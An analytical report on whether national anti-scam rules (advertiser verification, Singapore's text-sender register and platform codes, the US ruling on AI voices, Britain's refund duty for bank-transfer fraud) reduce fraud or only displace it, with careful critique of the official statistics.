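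Thailand's rule is the newest. Platforms must check each advertiser's identity documents, or use an approved digital identity system, before they publish an advert, and each check is valid for up to a year, according to a law firm's summary, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Mandates Advertiser Identity Verification for Social Media Platforms* (2026). A week before the rule took effect, RYT9's *ปิดช่องสแกมเมอร์!* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed it was ready to comply. One month of data is too little to judge the results.

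The European Union has no such rule but may get something close to it. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam adverts. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists advertiser verification among the possible remedies. A fine could reach 6 per cent of Meta's worldwide revenue, or more than $12 billion on 2025 figures. Meta rejects the findings, according to *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in the Oman Observer.

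Meta has expanded verification on its own but hasn't made it universal. In March 2026 Meta (2026) set a target for verified advertisers to bring in 90 per cent of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 per cent. The rest would come from low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop." Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) reports that Sezen Yeşil, a Meta policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, said in November that 50 per cent of advertisers had verified, though she may have meant only those in Türkiye. Verified advertisers could make up 50 per cent of advertisers and 70 per cent of revenue, because large advertisers spend more and tend to verify first.

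The ten per cent of revenue that Meta plans to leave unverified is about $20 billion, more than the $16 billion it once projected from scams and banned goods. In principle, every scam advert could fit inside that unverified part. How many do will depend on how well Meta distinguishes scammers from legitimate businesses, and before 2026 it let many suspected scammers keep advertising at a higher price.

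### Scam compounds that move or change victims

A fraud gang under pressure can move its workers to another country, or stay where it is and target victims of another nationality. Much fraud comes from scam centres in Southeast Asia, also called compounds, which cost consumers worldwide $63 billion a year according to estimates cited by Meta's staff.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime reported in *Inflection Point* (April 2025) that as police pressure rose, fraud syndicates spread into more remote parts of Southeast Asia, and into Africa, South Asia and some Pacific islands. The agency attributed the spread partly to the industry's growth and partly to gangs hedging against further crackdowns. The hedging is displacement, but the growth would have happened without any police action.

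A new scam compound in another country is, by itself, poor evidence that a gang has moved. If ten compounds close in one place and ten open in another, the gangs have probably moved. If ten open and none close, the industry has grown. If a raid closes ten and fifteen open elsewhere, some of the fifteen may have been planned before the raid. Workers' accounts of where their bosses used to operate would help distinguish these cases, as would cryptocurrency addresses that stay in use after a move.

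Totals of deleted accounts can't show whether fraud has moved to another country. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in 2025. In December 2026 it claimed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams "in the last year", which looks like growth of almost half. But it gave the same figure of 159 million removed scam adverts both times, so the two statements probably cover the same year and define the accounts differently. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) describes an operation by 15 companies and police from ten countries against scam networks in West Africa. The operation shows that the networks exist there, but not that they came from Asia. West African gangs were running online scams long before the Asian compounds opened.

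China gives gangs a reason to choose foreign victims. Consultants hired by Meta concluded that Chinese authorities generally leave advertisers alone if their victims live abroad. Meta's staff called China the company's top "Scam Exporting Nation" and believed that about a quarter of all adverts for scams and banned products came from there. They also saw the rate of scams fall worldwide during China's October holiday, when hundreds of millions of people travel.

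That suggests that action where scammers work can protect many countries at once. In the second half of 2024 a special team at Meta cut the share of the company's Chinese revenue that came from banned adverts from 19 to 9 per cent. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said was always temporary, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16 per cent. The trade recovered quickly once the pressure stopped, but the figures don't show whether scammers moved to other countries in the meantime. Some of the agencies that sold Horwitz access to Chinese accounts were based in Vietnam and Estonia.

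### How to measure the shift

Researchers looking for displaced adverts should start with countries that shared campaigns with the regulated one. For Taiwan, these are probably places with many Chinese speakers, such as Hong Kong and Malaysia. These places are also bad controls, because adverts rerouted to them would make Taiwan's rule look more effective than it was.

One solution is to compare many countries by how exposed each was. Overlap here means the share of a country's scam-advert views, before the rule, that came from campaigns also running in Taiwan. In an invented example:

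| Country | Overlap with Taiwan before the rule | Change in scam-advert views after it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | +9% |
| B | 10% | +5% |
| C | 0% | +3% |

The figures fit the line *change = 3% + 0.2 × overlap*. Views would have grown by 3 per cent anyway, and displacement added 6 percentage points in country A and 2 in country B. If A had 50 million views a month and B had 100 million, 5 million views a month moved to the two countries, 3 million to A and 2 million to B. If Taiwan's total fell by 20 million a month, a quarter of the lost views moved to A and B.

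The example uses views because rerouting shows the same advert to more people, so the number of adverts running in country A might not change. Meta's Ad Library is most useful for finding the campaigns. Researchers could save copies of Taiwan's scam adverts before a rule starts and search for them in other countries afterwards. They should keep their search terms secret, because Meta built a keyword list for each country to mimic regulators' searches. The library shows only active adverts by default, so a later search can miss scam adverts that have stopped running.

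Surveys in countries without a rule would measure victims directly, but they are far too small to detect displacement from Taiwan. Suppose every scam in a country began with a Meta advert, and rerouting from Taiwan raised the number of victims by the 0.6 per cent calculated earlier. If 6 per cent of adults lose money to scams each year, a survey would need over six million people in each wave to detect the rise. A survey could detect displacement only if it came from a much larger market or went mostly to one country.

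The best test of whether national rules push fraudulent adverts abroad uses the rules' staggered start dates. If they do, unregulated countries that shared campaigns with Taiwan should have seen a rise in these adverts around January 2025, and those that shared campaigns with Singapore should have seen one that spring. A worldwide trend, such as cheaper AI tools, would not be expected to cause sudden rises on those dates in just those countries. Thailand is especially useful because it should have received adverts from Taiwan in early 2025 and then exported them after its own rule began.

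The test needs to allow for Meta's own decisions. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives chose to concentrate their work against scams on countries where they feared regulation soon. A neighbour of Taiwan where Meta did not fear regulation soon could have more scam adverts than before because Meta was doing less to stop them there, even if no advert had moved. Meta could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing how many times it showed each blocked campaign in each country before and after the block. The European Commission has already formally questioned Meta about scam adverts and could ask for those figures.

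### Whether a national rule only moves the harm

Meta's staff came close to arguing that a rule in one country achieves nothing overall. Platforms sell adverts worldwide, scammers don't care where victims live, and scammers who can't reach Taiwanese viewers will spend the same money on reaching others. On this view, the public money Taiwan spent has moved scams to other countries, which may be less able to cope with them.

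The argument is right about the mechanism, but it holds only if the offset is close to 100 per cent. Adverts that use a local language or a local celebrity have no obvious second market. Scammers who lose a profitable audience must turn to a less profitable one or pay for verified accounts, and some will earn too little to continue. Displacement usually offsets only part of the reduction in fraud, and Reuters' account of the documents does not show that this case is different.

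A government also has a particular duty to its own residents. Taiwan's legislature can protect people in Taiwan but has no power to verify advertisers in Brazil, and few people would want it to stop protecting its residents for that reason. But it can't fairly present the whole fall in scam adverts as fraud prevented. The people who see the rerouted adverts also have a complaint, although it is better directed at the platform that reroutes them than at Taiwan.

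National rules can also push other governments to act. Suppose two countries each suffer 100 units of harm. A rule removes 60 units from the country that adopts it, and 30 of those move to the other country unless it has the same rule:

| | Harm in A | Harm in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the rule | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Only A has it | 40 | 130 | 170 |
| Both have it | 40 | 40 | 80 |

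A rule in one country prevents 30 units and rules in both prevent 120, so each rule makes the other more valuable. Each country is better off with the rule whatever its neighbour does, provided the rule costs less than it saves. Verification could therefore spread without a treaty, unlike climate policy, where every country is tempted to let the others pay.

It is too early to say that displacement has started to drive adoption. Thailand followed Taiwan and Singapore, but it already had a serious scam problem of its own. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024, before Taiwan passed its law, so rerouted Taiwanese adverts can't have prompted them.

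Meta has also worked to slow the spread of verification rules. Its internal playbook for dealing with regulators starts a year before an expected rule. Meta first offers voluntary verification and asks for time to let it work. Six months later it verifies only "new and risky" advertisers, and if the government still insists on a rule, it asks for an extension. In 2025 Meta staff helped Hong Kong's financial regulators draft a voluntary charter, and a lobbyist reported that the final wording required nothing new.

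Platforms would find it harder to put off countries that negotiated together, and a common rule would leave fewer countries for fraudulent adverts to move to. Cost is a weak objection to such a rule. Meta's staff thought they could introduce verification in any country in under six weeks. Meta could lose 4.8 per cent of its revenue, about $8 billion a year on 2024 figures, but much of that would be from the adverts the rule is meant to stop.

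Verifying advertisers in every country might still achieve less than the national results suggest. When only Taiwan and Singapore blocked unverified advertisers, a gang could ignore both and run its campaigns elsewhere. If every country blocked them, the gang would have to forge documents, rent a verified account or stop advertising, and it would have much more reason to forge. Meta's 29 per cent comes from a time when scammers had little reason to get around the rule. Governments planning worldwide verification should expect many more fake identities than Taiwan has seen, and should check identity documents against official registers as well as collecting copies.

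## Rules on phone calls, text messages and messaging platforms

Scammers who can't place adverts can still phone, text or message people, and governments usually regulate each of these channels separately. Singapore has rules for all of them, and its police publish scam counts by how the scammer first contacted the victim, so it is a better place than Taiwan to look for fraud that moves between channels.

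### Singapore's register of text senders

A business can send texts that show a name, such as a bank's, instead of a phone number. Scammers copied those names, and phones put the fake texts in the same thread as the bank's real ones. In March 2022 Singapore opened a register in which organisations reserve their names. Registration became compulsory on 31 January 2023, and phone networks began to label texts from unregistered names "Likely-SCAM". They were due to block such texts from the end of July, according to Commsrisk, a news site on telecoms fraud. The rule doesn't apply to texts from ordinary mobile numbers.

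Singapore's telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), was reporting success before registration was compulsory. IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023) reports a 64 per cent fall in text scams between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. However, the first of those quarters included a wave of fake texts impersonating the bank OCBC. iTnews Asia's *SMSes from non-registered firms to be labelled as "likely scam"* (2023) mentions 26 customers who lost about S$140,000, but the final toll was 790 customers and S$13.7 million (about US$11 million).

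This is the same problem as Taiwan's peak week. According to IMDA, texts made up 10 per cent of scam reports in 2021 and about 8 per cent in the second quarter of 2022. Applying those shares to the police totals gives about 600 text scams in an average quarter of 2021 and about 540 in the later quarter. Measured from the 2021 quarterly average, text scams fell by about 9 per cent instead of 64.

IMDA later reported that text scams fell by 70 per cent in the three months after registration became compulsory, but it did not give the counts. The longer record is more convincing. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* shows 450 scams that began with a text, down from about 2,400 in 2021. That is a fall of about 80 per cent, while the total number of scams rose by 56 per cent. The register probably caused much of the fall, although networks also started filtering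 texts in 2022.

Some of the fake texts have moved to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, which the register doesn't cover. In 2026 the police were seeing phishing messages there from bogus courier companies, but they did not say how many.

### Calls and messaging apps after the register

Since December 2022 Singapore's networks have also blocked calls from abroad that falsely display a Singaporean number. Calls from abroad showing the country's +65 prefix fell by 97 per cent, from about 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million a year later, according to IMDA.

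Phone scams in Singapore still rose, from about 1,500 in the first half of 2022 to about 3,900 in the first half of 2023, based on each channel's share of cases in the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scams And Cybercrime Statistics 2023* (2023). In 82 per cent of the 2023 cases, the caller posed as a friend of the victim. A caller who claims to be an old friend with a new number does not need to imitate a bank's number.

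Scams on messaging apps doubled over the same period, from about 3,200 to 6,600. The police described scams as "increasingly migrating" to platforms such as WhatsApp, but there were only about 1,100 to 1,400 text scams in the first half of 2022. Even if all of them had moved to messaging apps, they would explain at most about two-fifths of the increase. Phishing, the usual purpose of a fake bank text, accounted for only about 600 of the WhatsApp cases in the first half of 2023. Most of the WhatsApp cases were job scams, in which victims pay to unlock commissions for simple online tasks.

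The table gives the police figures for the first half of each year. The channel figures for 2022 and 2023 are approximate because the police published them as percentages.

| First half of | All scams | Messaging apps | Social media | Phone calls | Losses (S$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13,576 | 3,200 | 3,800 | 1,500 | 342 |
| 2023 | 22,853 | 6,600 | 5,400 | 3,900 | 309 |
| 2024 | 26,563 | 8,358 | 7,726 | 2,763 | 522 |
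| 2025 | 19,644 | 4,731 | 5,883 | 3,206 | 500 |
| 2026 | 16,821 | 4,636 | 4,488 | 1,631 | 411 |

### The Online Criminal Harms Act

Scams in Singapore peaked in the first half of 2024, just as the government began to regulate platforms. The Online Criminal Harms Act came into force in February 2024 and allows officials to order the removal of content and accounts that criminals use. That June, the authorities issued two codes of practice under the act. These required Meta, Telegram, WeChat and Carousell (a marketplace app) to have systems for disrupting scams.

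The police can also issue directives that require particular measures. They issued one to Meta in September 2025 and others to Apple and Google that November, all aimed at impersonation. New codes followed on 17 August 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The codes extend to iMessage, FaceTime and Google's messaging and video-call services, and platforms must check that anyone advertising financial services has a licence. A law that parliament passed on 9 September will raise the maximum fine from S$1 million to S$10 million (US$7.8 million), as Sun (2026) reports in *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*. The higher limit applies to each instance of non-compliance, according to AsiaOne's *New anti-scam Bill empowers authorities to fine online service providers* (2026).

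In 2025 reported scams fell by 27.6 per cent, from 51,501 to 37,308, and losses by 17.9 per cent to S$913.1 million (about US$710 million). On the services named in the June 2024 codes, cases fell by 36.5 per cent. The police took this as a sign that the codes work.

The timing supports the view that the codes helped. Cases had risen every year since 2021 and began to fall in the half-year after the codes. Several tougher measures, including caning for scammers from 30 December 2025, came too late to have started the decline. But the size of the codes' effect is uncertain.

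- Scams on all other channels together fell by about 14 per cent in 2025. With those channels as a control, the fall on the designated services shrinks from 36.5 to about 26 per cent.
- The baseline was unusually high for Telegram. Singapore Police Force figures show cases there rising by 95.7 per cent in 2024, before they fell by 44.7 per cent in 2025. That left Telegram with about 8 per cent more scams than in 2023.
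- Cases on Shopee, a shopping platform outside the 2024 codes, fell by 60.4 per cent, while cases on Carousell fell by 24.6. Shopee's numbers are tiny, however (about 70 cases in 2025).
- In the first half of 2026 cases on designated services fell by 14.1 per cent, almost the same as the 14.4 per cent fall in all scams.

The June 2024 codes did not cover TikTok either, and scams that began there rose by 37.8 per cent in 2025. This looks like displacement. ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025), from the government's anti-scam service, reports that TikTok cases more than doubled in the first half of 2025. That implies fewer than about 750 cases in the first half of 2024 and more than 1,200 in the second, so the jump came soon after the codes. Cases then levelled off, with 1,244 in the first half of 2026.

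Few cases moved to TikTok, though. TikTok had about 750 more cases in 2025 than in 2024, while the designated services had about 11,300 fewer. Even if every extra TikTok case had come from a designated service, that would have offset only 7 per cent of the fall.

### Losses that the police later revised

Singapore's loss figures are less reliable than its case counts, because the police revise them heavily. They first put losses for the first half of 2024 at S$385.6 million, then raised the figure to S$522.4 million after reclassifying cases, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). The figure for the first half of 2025 has also gone up, from S$456.4 million to S$500.2 million. The same two half-years therefore give three different results:

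| First half of 2025 compared with first half of 2024 | Change in losses |
|---|---|
| Both figures as first published | +18% |
| 2025 as first published, 2024 as revised (the official announcement) | −12.6% |
| Both figures as revised | −4% |

The 17.9 per cent fall that the police announced for the first half of 2026 also compares a first-published figure with a revised one. Comparing the first-published figures for both periods gives a fall of 10 per cent. The final fall could be larger or smaller, because revisions can also lower a figure, as when the police cut theirs for the first half of 2023 from S$334.5 million to S$309.4 million.

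A fall in reporting may also have contributed to the 2025 drop in cases. Online shopping scams accounted for over a third of the drop. Their number fell by 42.5 per cent but losses from them fell by only 4.6 per cent, as would be expected if people who lost small sums stopped reporting. The Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) adds that the median loss across all scams rose from S$1,389 to S$1,644. A real fall in small-loss scams would produce the same pattern, and the police figures come with no victim survey that could show which explanation is right. In the first half of 2026, shopping scams rose again, by 19.3 per cent, and the median loss across all scams dropped to S$1,350.

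### From fake friends to fake officials

The more expensive shift in 2025 was between types of scam. Cases in which the scammer posed as a government official rose by 123.6 per cent, from 1,504 to 3,363, while fake-friend calls fell from 4,179 to 1,551. Both types rely heavily on phone calls. In government-official scams, a fake bank or insurance employee usually reports a suspicious transaction and passes the victim to a "police officer", who accuses the victim of money laundering and tells them to move their savings to a "safety account".

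If the same gangs switched scripts, the new official-impersonation cases offset 71 per cent of the fall in fake-friend calls. Fake-friend losses fell by S$8.9 million, while official-impersonation losses rose by S$91.6 million, about ten times as much. In Taiwan, by contrast, the type of scam that grew took far less from each victim than the type that shrank.

It is unknown whether gangs switched from fake-friend calls to impersonating officials. Different groups may run the two scams, since a fake-friend call needs only one plausible caller, while impersonating officials takes several people and sometimes a courier to collect cash. In the first half of 2026, both types fell and phone scams overall halved. Losses to fake officials dropped by 31.7 per cent to S$90.8 million, so they are no longer evidence of a steady shift towards that scam.

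AI probably plays some part in these scams, but the police do not count the cases that involve it. They describe criminals who pose as company executives and use "digital manipulation", including in Zoom meetings, to persuade staff to make payments. Losses to business email compromise, the wider category that includes this impersonation, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026. That total covers only 262 cases, so a few large ones could account for the rise.

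### The American ruling on AI voices

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, ruled on 8 February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law already prohibited most calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called had agreed to them. Telemarketers need written consent, and emergency calls are exempt. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The ruling stopped callers from arguing that a cloned voice was neither artificial nor prerecorded, but it created no new offence.

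The best-known enforcement case concerned calls made before the FCC's ruling and did not depend on it. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the primary. The calls were meant to influence an election, not to take money. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind them, $6 million for falsifying the caller's number. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million over failures to check who was calling. In June 2025 the Supreme Court weakened the FCC's interpretations of the 1991 law by holding that trial courts need not follow them in private lawsuits.

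Unwanted calls fell slightly after the ruling, and losses to phone scams rose. YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, estimated that Americans received about 55 billion automated calls in 2023 and 53 billion in 2024. Many of those calls were legal, such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls more than halved between 2021 and 2024, but most of that decline came before the ruling. People reported to the FTC that they lost about $850 million in 2023 and about $950 million in 2024 to scams that began with a phone call.

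None of these series separates AI voices from other calls. The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints covers 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. No published study appears to isolate the ruling's effect, which would be difficult because the ruling applied nationwide on the same day and left no state as a control. Legitimate telemarketers have more reason to obey the ruling than a criminal who clones a grandchild's voice, whom it seems unlikely to deter because that call was already fraud.

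Researchers could learn more by recording the calls that arrive at unused phone numbers. Running the same detection software on recordings from before and after February 2024 would show whether the share of calls with generated voices changed. However, the recordings would mostly capture mass calling and miss calls aimed at specific victims.

### One app's count in the Philippines

Whoscall, an app that identifies callers and flags suspicious texts on its users' phones, recorded the sharpest fall in text scams. It counted 822,634 scam texts in the Philippines in 2025, down 86.6 per cent from 6,157,517 in 2024, according to GMA News' *SMS scams drop 86.6% in 2025; scammers shift to making calls* (2026). The company attributes the fall to closures of scam centres, better blocking by phone networks and public awareness, and says that scammers have shifted to calls.

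Its own figures don't show such a shift. Scam calls also fell, by 21.84 per cent, from 610,688 to 477,302. Their share of what the app flagged rose from 9 to 37 per cent because texts fell faster. Calls halved between the third and fourth quarters, while the number of text scammers that Whoscall identified nearly doubled.

The company blames the late rise partly on devices that imitate a phone mast and send texts directly to nearby phones, so networks cannot filter them. Suspicious links, which Whoscall counts separately, more than tripled, from 13,602 in the first quarter to 49,431 in the fourth.

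Counts from one app are weak evidence even when they all point the same way. The total depends on three things:

*scam texts flagged = active users × scam texts per user × share that the app recognises*

If the number of active users, the number of scam texts each receives and the share of those texts the app recognises all halved, the company would report a fall of 87.5 per cent, almost exactly the Philippine figure, although each user would be receiving only half as many scam texts as before. GMA's report gives neither the number of active users nor the recognition rate. App users also differ from other people. Those who install a scam blocker are probably more careful, and new users may have joined because they were receiving a lot of scam texts. Whoscall's maker also sells protection against scams and works with the Philippine government agency that hosted the announcement.

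The company's statements for different countries also conflict. Its Taiwanese parent, Gogolook, counted about 25 million scam calls and texts in Taiwan in 2025, down 36.97 per cent, and called this the steepest decline in Asia, according to Focus Taiwan's *Phone, text scam attempts fall 36.97% year-on-year in Taiwan* (2026). Yet the company's figures for the Philippines show a larger fall, of 81 per cent, in calls and texts combined. The two announcements may use different definitions, so they are not a sound basis for ranking countries.

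Whoscall could make its data more useful by publishing flagged texts per active user, counting only people who had the app throughout both years. This would still measure attempts rather than victims, but users joining or leaving would no longer affect the figure.

### How much moved and how much stopped

Singapore's police disrupted 19 per cent fewer scam-related mobile lines in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but more websites and online accounts, which they consider consistent with scammers shifting to online platforms. The online share of scams did rise, from 84.1 per cent in 2025 to 89.0 per cent in the first half of 2026. But the number of online scams fell slightly, from roughly 15,700 per half-year in 2025 to 15,000 in the first half of 2026, while phone scams fell a lot. The online share could therefore have risen without any scammers moving there from other channels.

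Scams seem to have moved only modestly between channels in Singapore. The largest possible shift that can be measured was to TikTok, equal to about 7 per cent of the fall in scams on regulated platforms. The shift from texts to messaging apps could have been larger relative to the number of text scams, but texts never accounted for more than about a tenth of Singapore's scams, so closing that channel barely affected the total. Scammers' switch from posing as friends to posing as officials may have cost victims far more than any change of channel, and counting scams by channel would have missed it.

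Singapore also has the only good evidence of a net reduction. Reported scams fell by 37 per cent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, with declines in every main channel. Losses fell by 21 per cent, subject to revision. Some of the decline may be due to lower reporting, and it can't be attributed to any single rule, but displacement within the country can't explain a fall in the total.

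The Philippine figures suggest that fewer scam texts reached Whoscall's users, by an unknown amount, but they do not measure whether fewer Filipinos lost money. In the United States, the ruling on AI voices has no measured effect in either direction. The lack of a visible effect in the loss figures is weak evidence that the ruling failed, because reported losses to the cloned-voice "distress" calls it might have prevented were only about $5 million in 2025, too little to show up in a total of nearly $1 billion.

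## Rules on banks and payments

A scam pays only if the money reaches someone who works for the scammer. Scammers in Singapore could contact victims by text, call or several apps, but they have far fewer ways to collect a large sum. Most of those ways run through banks, which check who their customers are, record every payment and can hold one back.

A rule on payments should therefore be harder to escape than a rule on adverts or texts, and it should affect more kinds of scam, because gangs reuse the same accounts. AI also helps criminals less here, because each new account needs an identity that passes the bank's checks, although deepfakes may be weakening those checks. In a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two firms that sell fraud detection, describe criminals using deepfakes to open accounts.

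Scammers can still tell victims to pay by card, send money abroad, buy cryptocurrency or hand cash to a courier. A payment rule's effect depends on how many victims they can get to switch to these methods.

### Britain's refund duty

Since 7 October 2024 British banks and other payment firms have had to refund customers whom scammers trick into making a bank transfer, known as authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The victim's bank pays the refund, usually within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, compares these rules with the earlier voluntary code. In 2023 firms in the code refunded 68 per cent of their customers' APP fraud losses, while firms outside it refunded 17 per cent. Before the new rules, receiving banks generally paid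 nothing, so they had little financial reason to look for customers who were collecting money for scammers.

The duty protects individuals, very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 a claim. Victims have 13 months to claim, and a bank may withhold the first £100. It can refuse a customer who did not take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable. The duty does not cover foreign transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or transfers to another account that the victim controls.

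After the duty began, banks refunded 65 per cent of the losses that Frontier Economics counted, up from 54 per cent. The regulator's figure is higher, at 88 per cent for the 18 months to March 2026, because it leaves out claims that banks judged ineligible (PSR, 2026). Customers made about 438,300 claims in that period, of which 301,500 were in scope.

### Up 21 per cent and down 21 per cent

British banks' own figures show APP fraud getting worse since the duty began:

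| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 232,427 | 231,474 | 248,070 |
| Losses (£ million) | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

Losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). But they were about the same as in the second half of 2025, so the rise may have levelled off.

Most of this money moves through Faster Payments, Britain's system for near-instant bank transfers. According to UK Finance, losses on the system rose by 21 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics found that they fell by 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, between 2023 and the first year of the duty.

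The main difference is that UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim made the payment. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, according to data from Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims. If so, many of the investment scams behind claims closed in 2025 would have started before the duty. These claims matter because investment scams account for £114 million of the £117 million rise in losses since 2023.

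This explanation will be harder to defend if losses keep rising. The duty began in October 2024, eighteen months before the middle of the first half of 2026.

Excluding investment scams also doesn't remove the whole disagreement, because UK Finance's total is then flat, at £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025. Excluding foreign transfers as well, which Frontier Economics doesn't count, would give a fall of about 12 per cent if none of them went to investment scams, and a smaller fall if many did. The banks' figures therefore support a smaller fall than 21 per cent, although some of the 2025 claims date from before the duty.

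Frontier Economics' method could overstate the fall. The firm collected its data in December 2025, when many recent victims had yet to come forward, so it counted only scams that victims reported within six months. In 2023 those made up 80 per cent of reported losses. If scams cost £400 million a year both before and after the duty, but gangs switched to scams that victims take longer to report, the share reported within six months might drop from 80 to 65 per cent. The count would then fall from £320 million to £260 million, or 19 per cent, with no fall in fraud. The growth of investment scams makes some shift of this kind likely. On the other hand, the prospect of a refund may lead victims to report sooner, which would hide part of a real fall.

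A second round of data would largely settle the question. After March 2027, analysts could compare scams from before and after the duty, counting all those reported within 18 months.

### How much of the fall came from the duty

In its announcement of the evaluation, the PSR describes the £73 million fall as "due to the policy", but Frontier Economics concludes only that the duty caused at least part of it. Frontier can't say how much because the duty applied to every firm at once, which left no control group.

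Losses were also falling before the duty began. The consultancy Plenitude's summary, *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*, shows that losses were 18 per cent lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, and cases were 13 per cent lower. Banks may have acted early, since the regulator published the final rules in December 2023. Frontier Economics allows for this by using April to December 2023 as its baseline. But losses could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the duty.

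The best evidence for an effect is that firms with high rates of scam money, which had the most to lose from the duty, cut those rates far more than firms with low rates. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut it by 52 to 94 per cent. The five that had received the least cut it by no more than 23 per cent, and some didn't cut it at all. Some of this could be regression to the mean, but less than in Taiwan's peak week, because each firm's starting rate is an average over nine months.

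Firms' own accounts are consistent with this. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code told the evaluators that the duty was the main reason for its new spending, which included machine-learning models and the ability to hold risky payments. Firms in the code said the duty mostly sped up existing plans.

Frontier Economics thinks fraud would otherwise have grown, partly because of AI. If so, its estimate is too low. Comparing Britain with Ireland gives a rough check. The total value of fraudulent payments in Ireland rose by 27 per cent in 2025, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). Britain's total rose by 4 per cent, so it fell by 18 per cent relative to Ireland's. But one small country is a weak control, and British measures may have pushed some fraud into Ireland.

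### Foreign transfers, cryptocurrency and cards

Losses rose on several routes outside the duty, though not on all of them:

| Route outside the duty | Losses in 2023 (£ million) | Losses in 2025 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers abroad | 25.9 | 69.6 |
| Transfers within the same bank | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | about 59 | about 153 |
| Remote purchases with stolen card details | 360.5 | 423.5 |
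| Transfers through Bacs, a slower system used for wages and bills | 27.9 | 19.1 |
| Cash handed to a scammer | not counted | not counted |

The cryptocurrency figures are Frontier Economics' estimates from a survey of 13 firms, and the rest are UK Finance's.

Transfers abroad are the clearest sign of displacement. Losses on them stayed between £22 million and £29 million a year from 2020 to 2023. Consumers' share of the rise since then is about £39 million a year. If the duty caused all of that increase, it would offset 53 per cent of the £73 million fall. However, more than half of the rise came in 2024, when the duty was in force for less than three months. Either gangs moved as soon as banks began to tighten their checks, or something else also drove the increase.

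The rise in payments to cryptocurrency exchanges is larger but is weaker evidence about the duty's effect, because it began in the spring of 2023, before the regulator had settled the rules. Many of these payments also travel over Faster Payments, so they are already in the total that fell by 21 per cent, and subtracting their growth from that fall would count it twice. Because they grew while the total fell, the payments that banks must refund probably fell by more than £73 million.

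Card fraud is a poor match too. The number of remote purchases with stolen card details was already up 26 per cent in the first half of 2024, according to Finextra's *APP fraud declines in H1; card not present cases up by 26%*. Losses from criminals breaking into online, mobile and telephone bank accounts fell from £152 million in 2023 to £104 million in 2025. Total losses from unauthorised fraud were almost the same in both years, so there is no sign of a large net move into it.

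UK Finance's members recorded 17 per cent fewer cases of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026. But Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reports more than 220,000 filings to the National Fraud Database, a record for a first half, with account takeovers and identity fraud driving the rise. UK Finance counts only cases in which someone lost money. If the database also includes failed attempts, criminals could be trying more often and succeeding less.

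Frontier Economics' estimate of the net benefit depends heavily on displacement. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and paperwork, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. After adding £18 million for slow scams not yet reported and subtracting the whole £39 million rise in foreign transfers, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. The evaluators still expect a gain because they think fraud would have grown without the duty.

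Scammers also changed what they told victims. Banks group APP scams by whether the victim meant to pay someone else, such as a solicitor whose invoice a criminal altered, or meant to pay the scammer, such as a fake shop. Between 2021 and 2025, losses to the first kind fell by £145 million and losses to the second rose by £138 million. These similar amounts don't clearly show displacement, because losses to both kinds fell from 2021 to 2023 and nearly all the growth in the second kind came later. A bank's warning that an account name doesn't match doesn't help a customer who trusts the person being paid.

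### Whether refunds raise reporting or make people careless

As in Taiwan, refunds may lead more victims to report, but Frontier Economics found no evidence that this happened. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the policy, and only half of victims asked for a refund.

That survey took place three months after the duty began, so it can't show whether victims became more likely to claim. The PSR's *One year on* draws on a survey that included 506 people scammed since November 2024. That sample is large enough to estimate the share who claim to within about 4 percentage points, but measuring a change requires asking earlier victims the same question.

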